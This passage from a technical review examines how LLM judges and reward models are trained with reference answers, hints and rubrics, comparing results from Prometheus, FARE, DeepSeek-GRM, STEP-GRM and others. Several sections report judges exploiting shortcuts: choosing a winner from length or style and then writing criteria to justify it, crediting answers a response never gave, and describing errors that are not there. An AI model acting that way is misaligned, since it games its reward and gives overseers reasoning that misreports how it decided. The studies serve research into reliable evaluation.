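A judge can learn without references. Llama-2-Chat 7B, the base model for these judges, scored 0.463 on the new rubrics before training, even with a reference in its prompt. The judge trained without references scored 0.626.

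The size of the loss on new rubrics partly reflects how Kim and colleagues made the test. As in the training data, GPT-4 wrote each response to earn a particular score. It was given the reference and had to match the reference's length, so a response meant to earn a 3 is probably something like a weakened version of the reference.

Vicuna Bench is a fairer test, because four ordinary chat models wrote the responses and GPT-4 scored them afterwards. The loss from leaving out the reference falls from 0.221 to 0.108 on this benchmark, and the loss from leaving out the rubric is almost as large, at 0.102. The claim that references matter most holds mainly on data that GPT-4 wrote after being given the reference.

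Unlike JudgeLM, Prometheus writes its feedback before its score, and it sometimes compares the answer with the reference there. When it graded an answer about why people shop at small local businesses, it wrote that the answer could have discussed the advantages of large chains, as "the reference response" did. Without a reference in the prompt, the judge can't make that comparison and has to base the criticism on something else.

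In one set of tests, Kim and colleagues gave Prometheus no references. They wanted to see whether it could serve as a reward model, so they gave it pairs of answers that people had compared. It scored each answer separately, and when they needed a winner, they repeated the scoring until one answer scored higher. The labels were human preferences, which avoids the problem of evaluating GPT-4 on a test it generated.

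| Judge | HHH Alignment, 221 pairs (% correct) | MT-Bench human judgments (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B, untrained | 72.85 | 51.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 80.09 | 55.14 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, untrained | 73.76 | 52.34 |
| Prometheus 13B | 79.19 | 57.72 |
| GPT-4 | 88.69 | 63.87 |

Both judges had seen a reference in every training example, and both outperformed their starting models when tested without one. Training on grading data doesn't always help. Another judge that Kim and colleagues trained from the 13-billion-parameter model, on a different grading dataset with only 12 rubrics, scored lower than its starting model on both tests (67.42% and 46.89%).

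The gains are modest, though. On HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus got about 12 more pairs right than the model did before training. Almost all of that gain came from the honesty questions, where accuracy rose from 55.74%, close to guessing, to 75.41%. On harmlessness, Prometheus did slightly worse than the untrained model.

### Taking the reference away from Prometheus 2

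Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, tested the same judges with and without references against the same human scores, which measures more directly how much the judges had come to depend on references. To build Prometheus 2, they trained one judge to score single answers and another to choose between pairs, giving both a rubric and a reference answer, and then merged the two judges' weights into one model. They did this with Mistral-7B and with the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

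Both tests use scores from 1 to 5. BiGGen Bench has 2,840 human judgments with criteria written for each question, and FLASK has 2,000 responses to 200 prompts. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and human scores.

| Judge | BiGGen Bench, no reference | BiGGen Bench, with reference | FLASK, no reference | FLASK, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.331 | 0.374 |
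| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.403 | 0.455 | 0.425 | 0.545 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, untrained | 0.320 | 0.322 | 0.377 | 0.386 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.424 | 0.472 | 0.411 | 0.555 |
| GPT-4 | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.616 | 0.679 |

Without references, both trained judges still did better than the models they came from. The smaller judge scored 0.403 and 0.425, compared with 0.305 and 0.331 for untrained Mistral. Kim, Suk and colleagues suggest a slightly smaller improvement because they compare the judge's results with the 0.310 and 0.374 that Mistral reached with a reference. The trained judge beat those scores too, even without a reference.

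The table also shows that the judges depended more on references after training. Before training, a reference raised Mixtral's correlation by only 0.002 on BiGGen Bench and 0.009 on FLASK. After training, the increases were 0.048 and 0.144. For the smaller model, they grew from 0.005 and 0.043 to 0.052 and 0.120. Kim, Suk and colleagues conclude that training with references teaches a judge to base its verdicts on the reference it receives.

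In three of four comparisons, more than half of the gain from training remained when the prompt had no reference. On BiGGen Bench, training raised the smaller judge's correlation by 0.145 with a reference and by 0.098 without one, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. The share was similar for the larger judge on BiGGen Bench and about 55% for the smaller judge on FLASK. For the larger judge on FLASK, it was only a fifth, with the gain falling from 0.169 to 0.034. Without references, the larger Prometheus 2 scored below the smaller one on FLASK, although its starting model was better.

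These judges learned both to grade in general and to grade by comparison with a reference. The table can't show whether learning to use references made them worse at grading in general. That would take a third judge, trained on the same data without references and tested on the same bare prompts. Kim, Suk and colleagues didn't train one. If it had scored 0.40 on BiGGen Bench, training with references would have done no harm, and if it had scored 0.45, training with references would have made the judge much worse at grading without them.

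Results were similar on three pairwise tests that compared the judges' choices with human preferences, also without references. The smaller Prometheus 2 model beat Mistral on all three, by between 7 and 14 points. The larger model beat Mixtral by 8.14 points on HHH Alignment and 6.48 on a set of pairs from another judge project, but by only 0.54 on MT-Bench.

The merger accounts for part of this success. Before merging, the larger pairwise judge averaged 75.36% over the three tests, hardly better than untrained Mixtral's 74.56%, and on MT-Bench it scored 66.27%, below Mixtral's 71.42%. Merging it with the judge trained to score single answers raised the average to 79.15%. Both judges had trained with references, so the merger added no practice without them. But a reader who saw only the merged judge's scores would overestimate how well ordinary training on pairs with references carries over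 to prompts without them.

### Training on both formats at once

Xu and colleagues took the idea behind reference drop much further with the FARE judges, which they trained on 2.5 million examples of five tasks: checking an answer with a reference, checking one without a reference, comparing two answers, finding a wrong step in a solution, and giving a score. These judges can't succeed by comparing with a reference every time, because many of their prompts don't have one.

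FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, and FARE-8B from a version of Qwen3-8B that Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned on another model's judgments. The table compares each model before and after training on the mixture. JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench are pairwise tests that count a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the two responses in both orders. ProcessBench tests whether the judge can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, and uses a combined score instead of plain accuracy.

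| Test | Reference in the prompt | FARE-8B, before → after | FARE-20B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | No | 48.29 → 55.71 | 59.43 → 64.29 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | No | 40.59 → 51.05 | 50.51 → 57.05 |
| ProcessBench | No | 38.3 → 63.5 | 73.9 → 84.4 |
| VerifyBench | Yes | 92.45 → 93.20 | 91.95 → 94.95 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Yes | 72.60 → 78.40 | 83.60 → 85.10 |

Both judges improved with and without references, so training on the mixture evidently didn't improve one skill at the expense of the other. The gains were larger without references, but the judges had less room to improve on the ordinary VerifyBench set, where they already scored above 90%.

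It is harder to tell what the examples with references contributed. Xu and colleagues tested several features of their recipe, including the order of the examples and the share of judgments without an explanation, but they didn't train a version that left out any of the five tasks. Their results therefore don't show whether a judge trained only on the examples without references would have done better or worse on JudgeBench. They also don't report testing the judge on checking a single answer without a reference, so the tests with and without references differ in task as well as format.

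When Xu and colleagues told FARE-8B to give only its verdict, without written reasoning, its average on five pairwise tests rose from 66.0% to 69.2%. With the same instruction, FARE-20B's pairwise average barely changed (72.6% to 72.1%), but its ProcessBench score fell from 84.4 to 73.3. Judges seem to need to work through a solution to find the exact step where it goes wrong, but often not to choose the better of two answers. An experiment that uses only pairwise comparisons could therefore easily miss a loss of reasoning.

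Xu and colleagues also used FARE to supply rewards when training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions from several subjects. The judge always checked each answer against a reference answer. With FARE-20B as the judge, the model's average over six tests rose from 34.3 to 45.2. That final score was 14.1% higher, in relative terms, than after training with a string-matching program, and 9.4% higher than after training with a judge that another team had trained on the same kind of data. With FARE-8B, the final score was 8.8% and 4.4% higher than with those two alternatives.

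This is a good argument for training judges to use references well when they will be available, but it doesn't show what would happen on questions with no known answer. Xu and colleagues chose not to have their judges write their own references, so on such questions FARE would have to rely on its training without references.

### Copying judgments and earning rewards

All of these judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, but the argument that references weaken the incentive to solve problems was about reinforcement learning. This difference affects how the results carry over. JudgeLM and both versions of Prometheus learned to reproduce GPT-4's written judgments in full, including any independent criticism, whether or not the reference made the verdict obvious. An outcome reward in reinforcement learning gives no credit for reproducing that criticism, so a judge that ignored the question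 but still matched GPT-4's verdict would earn full reward, even though it would imitate GPT-4's written judgment poorly.

These results may therefore understate the effect reinforcement learning would have. The tie in JudgeLM shows that a judge trained on examples with references can still manage without them when it learns by copying GPT-4's judgments, but a judge rewarded only for its verdict might not develop the same ability.

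FARE's training comes closer to an outcome reward, because Xu and colleagues chose which of the judge's own judgments to train on by their verdicts alone. When a prompt included a reference, they were as likely to keep a judgment that only compared the final answers as one that solved the problem. When it didn't, the judge couldn't take that shortcut. Training on both kinds of prompt would therefore have kept the judge practising both comparing answers and solving problems, which may be why FARE improved on both kinds of test. To confirm this, Xu and colleagues would have needed to train a second judge by the same method on only the examples with references, then test it on prompts without them.

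## Aids used in training and then removed

The judges in the last section read their references in the prompt, so removing the references changed the task they had learned. A developer can avoid this by showing the references only to the model that produces the training material. The judge then never sees a reference, so it can't learn to compare answers with one.

The judge may learn to justify verdicts instead of reaching them, because a model that already knows the verdict can argue for it without working anything out. On the egg question, "7 × 12 is 84, so Answer B goes wrong at the first step" and "Answer A is more careful and easier to trust" both lead to A. A judge that learns to write the first kind of judgment can check the arithmetic in the next question, while one that learns the second kind will have to guess, because it has only learned how a confident judgment sounds.

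### Checks written with a solution in view

Zhang and colleagues set the pattern in 2024 with the judges of maths solutions described earlier. The training had five steps:

1. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 school maths problems, and a program marked each solution by its final answer.
2. Zhang and colleagues kept at most 16 right and 16 wrong solutions per problem.
3. Gemini checked these solutions step by step, with a reference solution in its prompt under the label "Expected Answer".
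4. They kept the checks whose verdict matched the program's, and dropped any solution on which half or more of the checks disagreed with the program.
5. They fine-tuned smaller Gemma models to write these checks from the problem and the candidate solution alone.

Gemini solved 73% of the test problems with a single attempt and 93.4% when the largest Gemma judge picked the best of several attempts. On competition problems, which the judge had never trained on, picking the best attempt raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6%.

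The Gemma judges also picked better solutions than Gemini did without a reference, even though Gemini was the more capable model and had written all their training checks. This suggests that the reference helped Gemini write better checks and that the smaller judges learned from them. Zhang and colleagues tested the reference's effect by training judges on checks written without one, and those judges did worse.

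The judges benefited from training on solving problems as well as from the reference. Mixing correct solutions in among the checks they trained on improved their judging on every task, but too many solutions made it worse again. Training on solutions gives a judge practice in solving problems, which a reference in the prompt would take away according to the argument about hidden solving.

The trained judges still write "Expected Answer" in their checks, although nothing in their prompts has that label. In one case, a candidate simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2. The judge wrote its own expected answer, correctly worked it out to be 3x/2 − 13, and rejected the candidate. Here the judge had learned to produce the missing reference by solving the step itself. The rejection was narrow, with the probability of "Yes" averaging 0.438 over 32 checks.

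The filter in step 4 looks only at verdicts, so it would keep a check that reaches the right verdict with partly false reasoning. In another example, a candidate correctly added 4, 2 and 1.5 hours to get 7.5 hours, then divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours as if the units matched. The judge found this mistake and rejected the solution, but it also marked the addition as wrong for not converting 90 minutes into hours, which the candidate had done.

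### Telling the writer the verdict

A model given a reference solution still has to find where the candidate went wrong. Hinted sampling gives the model the conclusion, which makes a justification much easier to write.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used hinted sampling to prepare training data for DeepSeek-GRM, a judge based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the judgments, each with its own criteria, a critique, and a score from 1 to 10 for every response. It judged the responses to each question three times without a hint and once with a hint naming the best response. The researchers discarded wrong judgments from both sets. They also left a question out of the unhinted set if all three judgments were right, because it was too easy.

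The same filter is much weaker when the prompt includes a hint, because a judgment can then pass by agreeing with the hint, whereas otherwise the model has to pick the best response itself, by reasoning or by luck. Liu, Wang and colleagues noticed that the hinted critiques sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

They then fine-tuned judges with and without each kind of data. They also trained every version on about a million general instruction examples. The overall score is the average of four benchmarks, two of which appear in the table. PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers.

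| Judgments used in fine-tuning | Overall | Reward Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted and unhinted | 68.8 | 84.5 | 59.6 |
| Unhinted only | 68.0 | 83.0 | 58.2 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 | 82.5 | 58.6 |
| Neither | 66.1 | 81.5 | 57.8 |

Hinted judgments helped on balance, adding 1.3 points on their own and 0.8 on top of the unhinted ones. Unhinted judgments helped more, adding 1.9 points on their own and 1.4 on top of the hinted ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts explain the difference.

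The table gives little support for this explanation. If shortcuts caused the harm, it should be clearest on PPE Correctness, where a judge has to work out which response is right. But there the judge trained only on hinted data did slightly better than the one trained only on unhinted data. The two sets also differ in size, because a question could supply two unhinted judgments but only one hinted one, and in difficulty, because the hinted set includes questions that the model couldn't judge correctly without help. Either difference could account for a gap of 0.6 points.

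The next stage was reinforcement learning without hints, so the judge had to reach the verdict itself, and a guess between two responses is wrong half the time. The overall score rose from 68.8 to 69.9. On the reasoning questions in Reward Bench, it rose from 79.2 to 83.8. Judgments also grew longer on those questions than on the other subsets, which would be consistent with the judge having stopped taking shortcuts. A judge trained only on general instruction data before reinforcement learning reached 68.7 overall, so training on the hinted and unhinted judgments added only 1.2 points to the final score.

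### The same judge with the true answer

The finished judge scored 59.8% on PPE Correctness, where guessing would give 50%. When Liu, Wang and colleagues put the true answer in its prompt, it scored 91.6%.

| Type of question | Without the true answer | With the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.6 | 99.8 |
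| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 59.8 | 75.9 |

This gap doesn't show that the judge had learned to depend on references, because its training prompts contained only questions and responses. It was still close to guessing on science and programming, so training without references doesn't by itself produce a judge that can work out the answers.

The judge scored low mostly because it lacked the answer. Given the answer, it could use it without special training, unlike the weaker judges in the JudgeLM tests, which did worse with a reference. Careless slips don't explain the low score, because they should cancel out over repeated judgments, and adding up the scores from 32 judgments of each question raised accuracy only from 59.8% to 60.4%. Providing the true answer helped least on instruction following, where many different responses can satisfy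 the same instruction.

However, a scalar reward model built on the same base model, with compatible training data, scored higher than 59.8%, reaching 66.7% without writing any reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of the responses, while a judge that writes out its reasoning has to be good enough at reasoning to examine them.

### A rubric that only the teacher reads

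Both of these methods use the aid to write text for the judge to copy. STEP-GRM, the method in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the aid during reinforcement learning to grade judgments the judge writes itself. It also rewards the judge for being right about individual criteria.

The judge reads a question and two responses, writes its own rubric, marks which response each criterion favours, and gives a verdict. For the egg question, a good judgment might be:

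```
1. The response should multiply the boxes by the eggs in each box.  neutral
2. The response should subtract the broken eggs.                    neutral
3. The response should do every calculation correctly.              A
Verdict: A
```

Chen, Zhao and colleagues started with about 109,000 pairs of responses from four public datasets covering conversation, maths and code. A very large model, Qwen3.5-397B, judged each pair in this format, and they kept the judgments whose verdict matched the dataset's label. They used 20,000 of these to fine-tune the judge, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning they chose 5,000 other pairs that the fine-tuned judge got right in two to six of eight attempts. This avoids groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong, from which GRPO learns almost nothing.

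**The rubric guidance.** During reinforcement learning, the judge writes a judgment from the bare prompt. The same model then reads a second prompt that includes the large model's rubric for that question. It writes nothing in this role, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues call the self-teacher. It only gives the probability of each token in the judgment that the student has already written. For every token, training compares the two probabilities:

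gap = log(probability with the rubric) − log(probability without it)

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × gap))

rubric loss = average over all tokens of (weight × gap)

The weight, or "gate", is 0.97 if the rubric doubles a token's probability, 0.5 if it makes no difference, and 0.03 if it halves the probability. With the teacher's probabilities treated as fixed, lowering this loss makes the tokens that the judge wrote more probable on the bare prompt, and those with high weights gain the most.

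The gate is essential. If all tokens had the same weight, the pushes would cancel out on average, because the judge samples its tokens from the same probabilities that training adjusts. The judge can therefore learn only from differences in weight. This would explain why the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.0 on two benchmarks without the gate, about the same as the 78.9 it averaged without any rubric guidance, compared with 79.7 with the full method.

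**The probe.** A good criterion is no use if the judge applies it wrongly. Chen, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model, the probe, on 10,000 single criteria from the large model's judgments. The probe reads the question, the two responses and one criterion, and answers A, B or tie. It doesn't see the judge's other criteria or its verdict, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them. It also stays frozen during reinforcement learning, which stops the probe and the judge from drifting together. The judge's reward has three parts:

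reward = (1 if the verdict is right) + (share of criteria on which the judge and the probe agree) + 0.2 × (format score)

If the probe agrees with all three marks in the egg judgment above and the format is perfect, the reward is 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. A judge that decides on A and then marks every criterion "A" agrees with the probe on only one of the three, so its reward is about 1.53. With an outcome reward alone, the two judgments would get the same reward. Training adds the rubric loss to the GRPO objective with a weight of 0.1. At test time, the judge uses neither the rubric nor the probe.

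### Better verdicts with worse reasons

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the judges' reasons had improved along with their verdicts, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their preferences. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned those explanations into criteria and compared them with the judge's. "Criteria match" measures how well the judge's criteria correspond to the human ones. "Criterion accuracy" measures how often the judge marks the right response on the criteria that match.

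| Training | Verdict accuracy | Criteria match | Criterion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Plus outcome reward only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Full method without the rubric guidance | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| Full method without the probe reward | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Full method | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Training with an outcome reward alone raised verdict accuracy by 2.18 points but lowered accuracy on individual criteria by 4.34 points. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the judge picking a winner from surface features, such as length or style, and then marking the criteria to support that choice. The training used no reference, so a judge can learn to justify its verdicts this way without seeing one.

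There is some doubt about the size of the fall, because a model did the matching and each judge writes its own criteria, so criterion accuracy is measured on a somewhat different set for each judge. But a second measure also indicates a fall. In a run without the probe reward, agreement with the probe dropped sharply during training even as the outcome reward kept rising.

Removing only the rubric guidance from training lowered verdict accuracy by 0.53 points, from 76.68 to 76.15. It lowered criterion accuracy by 2.38 points and the match with human criteria by 6.49. The judge mainly learned what to look for from the rubric, which had little effect on its verdicts. Removing the guidance also lowered scores on the two general benchmarks, by 1.4 points on RewardBench and 0.1 on RM-Bench.

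Rubric guidance didn't stop the judge from justifying its verdicts. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues kept the guidance and removed the probe reward, criterion accuracy was 56.45, still below the judge's 58.62 before reinforcement learning. Only a reward for the individual marks reversed the decline. The probe's training mattered more than its size, since an untrained model with 32 billion parameters made a worse probe than the trained one with 4 billion.

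The reference rubric also reveals more than the criteria, because the teacher's prompt labels each one with the response it favours. Chen, Zhao and colleagues kept only judgments with the right verdict, so these labels will usually point to the winner. The gate can then favour tokens such as the "A" after a criterion because the prompt has revealed the answer, which makes the guidance partly a hint about the verdict. Hong and colleagues' method, described earlier, does nearly the opposite with such tokens, leaving out the positions where the aid most narrows the teacher's choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues don't report a run with unlabelled criteria, which would separate the effect of the criteria themselves from the effect of revealing the winner.

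The method also helped less on questions that have to be worked out. On the maths questions in RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM scored 73.4, against 86.4 for JudgeLRM, a reasoning judge of the same size. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, STEP-GRM scored higher, with 84.8 against 60.5. STEP-GRM ran with its model's long-reasoning mode switched off, which probably lowered its maths score. One would also expect this pattern from a rubric that includes an instruction to check the arithmetic but doesn't supply the correct result.

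### Solvers taught by a better-informed copy

Most research on this kind of teaching concerns models that solve problems, and it gives reason to doubt how much the aid itself contributes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the main method, on-policy self-distillation, which resembles Hong and colleagues' way of training judges. The solver writes an attempt from the problem alone, while a copy of the solver is also given the reference solution. Training then moves the solver's next-token probabilities towards the copy's throughout the attempt. If the solver has written "7 × 12 = 8", for example, the copy will put nearly all its probability on "4" as the next digit.

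A solver that improves this way hasn't necessarily learned from the reference. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, ran the same training with the reference removed from the copy's prompt. They also varied what the reference contained, using 5,319 maths problems with six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. These are some of the results for Qwen3-1.7B after 100 training steps:

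| What the copy saw besides the problem | Gain over the untrained solver (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 |
| The right answer only | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| A full reasoning trace | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared without a reference, and a wrong reference answer did almost as well as no reference. The polished solution added 1.30 points to what the solver gained without a reference, but this result is not statistically significant after correction for testing six versions. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, gained 2.0 points from the full trace at step 50, but by step 100 it had fallen below its starting point with every kind of training tested.

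The copy could teach the solver without a reference because it ran in a mode meant for long reasoning, while the solver answered directly. Training on the copy's probabilities seems to have made the solver better at using abilities it already had. The content of the reference still mattered somewhat, since accuracy fell by about two points when Zhang, Chow and colleagues replaced a polished solution or a list of key steps with one from a different problem.

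The form of the aid may matter more than how much it reveals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, replaced the full solution with an outline of the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and the steps between them, leaving out the final answer. On three maths competitions, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.76% before training, 61.70% after training with full solutions, and 64.32% after training with outlines. They chose the checkpoint that scored best on these same tests, which favours the trained models, yet full solutions still brought no gain for a model of this size.

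Robert and Qader explain such results with a rule from robotics: an aid helps if the student can reconstruct it from the information available at test time, and does harm if the student has to take it for granted. A copy of the student that knows the answer has no reason to hesitate, so it gives low probability to words like "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to stop reconsidering. They cite relative losses of up to 17% among models that reason at length. By this rule, the bare answer should be the worst aid and a rubric one of the safer ones.

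The experiments only partly fit this explanation. In Zhang, Chow and colleagues' study, the bare answer did no harm when the solver answered directly. When the solver wrote long reasoning during training, the gains turned into losses with all three references tested. But in the direct-answer setting, exempting words like "wait" from the training pressure barely changed how often the solver used them and didn't improve accuracy, so the loss of these words may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

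*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closest to the comparison that is missing for judges. It compares a solver that had worked-out reasoning as a temporary hint during training with one that had the full hint throughout training. The solver that always had the hint did slightly better when tested with a correct hint, but worse with no hint or a shuffled one. Keeping the aid in the prompt throughout training seems to have created dependence in this case, as the theory predicts for judges trained by reinforcement learning.

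### Why judges may respond differently

STEP-GRM probably can't get the gain that solvers made without a reference. In the solver study, the copy and the solver worked in different modes. In STEP-GRM, the teacher and the student have the same weights and differ only in the extra prompt, so without the rubric there would be no systematic gap to learn from. The 0.8-point average gain on the two benchmarks is therefore more likely to come from the rubric and its labels, although it is small enough for chance to have played a part.

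Judges may also gain more from an aid than solvers do, because the outcome reward carries much less information about a judge's reasoning. A solver that reaches a correct answer such as 79 has probably worked it out, whereas a judge choosing between two responses has an even chance of being right by guessing.

Robert and Qader's rule also seems easier to satisfy for judges than for solvers. A solver has to produce the solution itself, while a pairwise judge is often given a correct one and only needs to recognise it. Many rubric criteria also recur from question to question, so a judge can learn to write them itself. However, it can reconstruct a hint that names the winner only by doing the whole judging task.

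Recognising a correct solution can still be too hard, as it was for DeepSeek-GRM on graduate-level science.

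## Training judges on supplied and generated rubrics

A rubric that contains the answer, such as 79 for the egg question, acts as a reference answer, whereas with one that only lists what to check, the judge still has to work out whether a response is correct. A rubric can also give away the verdict without containing an answer. Suppose one response suggests a day out at a museum, another suggests a picnic, and an annotator prefers the picnic. Someone who knows this might write "The response should suggest something outdoors", which sounds reasonable but reveals the preferred response for this pair. How much the judge has to work out for itself therefore depends a good deal on what the rubric's writer could see.

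### Judges that apply a supplied rubric

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a judge to mark answers to questions about images, such as charts and geometry problems. Several large models draft a rubric from the question, the image and the known answer, and a further step merges the drafts. Their instructions forbid them to put the answer in the text of a criterion. It goes in a separate field, which the judge often can't see. For the egg question, one item might look like this:

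```
Criterion:                The response states how many whole eggs are left.
Hidden from the judge:    79
Judge's output, Answer B: 77
Program's result:         no credit
```

For about 61% of the criteria in the training data, the judge only has to find the value that the response gives, and a program does the comparison. The rest need some interpretation, such as deciding whether an explanation means the same as the known one. For these, the judge does see a reference text, which serves as a short reference answer, and it gives a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1.

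Yu and colleagues had several frontier models apply each rubric to sampled responses and used the median mark on each criterion as the training label. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning on 18,251 examples, with one reward for valid output and another for the share of criteria it marked correctly. Each example has about three criteria, so the judge gets more detailed feedback than an outcome reward would give, but neither of its two rewards depends on its reasoning.

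| Training | Values extracted correctly | Marks given correctly | All criteria | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.1 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.3 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |

Part of the improvement was in following the format. The untrained model chose the right procedure for a criterion 82% of the time, and both kinds of training raised this to 100%. The figures measure agreement with other models that applied the same rubric, so they don't measure whether the rubric itself was good.

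A second test is more informative about shortcuts. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty responses, 250 of each of four types, and measured how often the judge gave them undeserved credit. They then gave the judge more information. The table omits irrelevant responses, which rarely received undeserved credit in any setting.

| What the judge could see | Ordinary responses, accuracy | No final answer, false credit | Plausible but wrong, false credit | Written to deceive, false credit |
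|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target values and image hidden | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image shown | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No limits, target values included | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |

The judge gave more credit to responses that never stated the target when it could see the target in its prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that it copied the target or anchored on it instead of reading the response. Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. If the judge had trained only with the targets hidden, the unfamiliar prompt could explain part of the rise.

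Giving the judge the image had a similar but smaller effect. The judge could work out the answer from the image and then credit it to a response that didn't contain it, which weakens the case for having a judge solve the question itself. In another case, the question asked which component of a power plant makes steam, and the response described the process at length without naming the boiler. A judge that marked the response directly gave it full credit, while the extraction method found no answer and gave it no credit.

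A rubric can avoid these leaks by leaving out anything specific to the question. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues used one general rubric to train a judge of mathematical proofs. The rubric gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The judge reads the problem and the proof without a reference solution, so it has to find the errors itself. In training, it received a higher reward the closer its score was to a human expert's.

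The judge could still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while describing errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the described errors were real, and added its assessment to the judge's reward. The judge's criticisms improved, and its scores stayed about as accurate as before.

### Judges that write their own criteria

Expert scores and question-specific rubrics are expensive, but a judge can write its own criteria instead. Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu, Wang and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether such criteria, or principles, help. They compared three settings: no principles, principles that each model wrote for itself, and a filtered set from GPT-4o. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses four times per question, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the right verdict.

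| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and a little from the filtered ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that good principles help but that models don't reliably write them. This conclusion is less secure because the filter used the right verdicts for the test questions, keeping only principles that had already led GPT-4o to the right response on each question. Some would have passed because they were good criteria, and others because they happened to favour that response.

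A single outcome reward covers the judge's principles, critique and scores, so training makes a principle more likely when the judgment that follows is right. The judge can still pick a winner first and then choose principles that support it. STEP-GRM addresses this problem by adding a reward for individual criteria.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards making the judge solve the problem. Its prompt tells the judge to classify each question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, the judge writes its own solution and evaluates the two responses against it. For a chat question, it writes a rubric, explains why the criteria matter, and applies them. Chen, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on judgments by stronger models, then trained it using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

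The judge's own solution serves as its reference answer, so the method should work better for judges that are good at solving problems. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports results consistent with this. On JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 scored 65.1% and 75.8%, depending on the starting model, and the 7-billion-parameter versions scored 58.4% and 49.7%. Size also affects other parts of judging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of telling the judge to solve the problem first.

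### Training a separate rubric writer

When one model writes both the criteria and the verdict, it's hard to tell how much of its performance comes from the criteria and how much from the judging. Some developers split the job between a rubric generator and a judge.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained such a pair, called Rubric-ARM. Both models started from Qwen3-8B. The generator reads only the question, and the judge reads the question, the two responses and the rubric. Training had four steps:

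1. Both models learned by supervised fine-tuning on synthetic rubrics and judgments.
2. With the generator frozen, the judge practised on its rubrics. It earned a reward for the right verdict and another for addressing every criterion and explaining its decision.
3. With the judge frozen, the generator wrote new rubrics. A rubric earned 1 if the judge reached the right verdict with it, and otherwise 0.
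4. Steps 2 and 3 alternated, each round on a new part of the data.

The judge goes first because the generator's reward is noisier. If the judge is right with probability p when it uses a given rubric, the spread of its own updates is:

variance = p × (1 − p) × (gradient size)²

The variance of the generator's updates has a similar term, plus a second one for the differences between rubrics. A poor judge increases this variance, since a good rubric may earn no reward. The claim that the generator's variance is larger depends on an assumption about the relative gradient sizes, but the ablation is consistent with the claim. The average score over ten tests fell from 74.8 to 72.4 when the generator was trained first, and to 72.6 when the format reward was left out.

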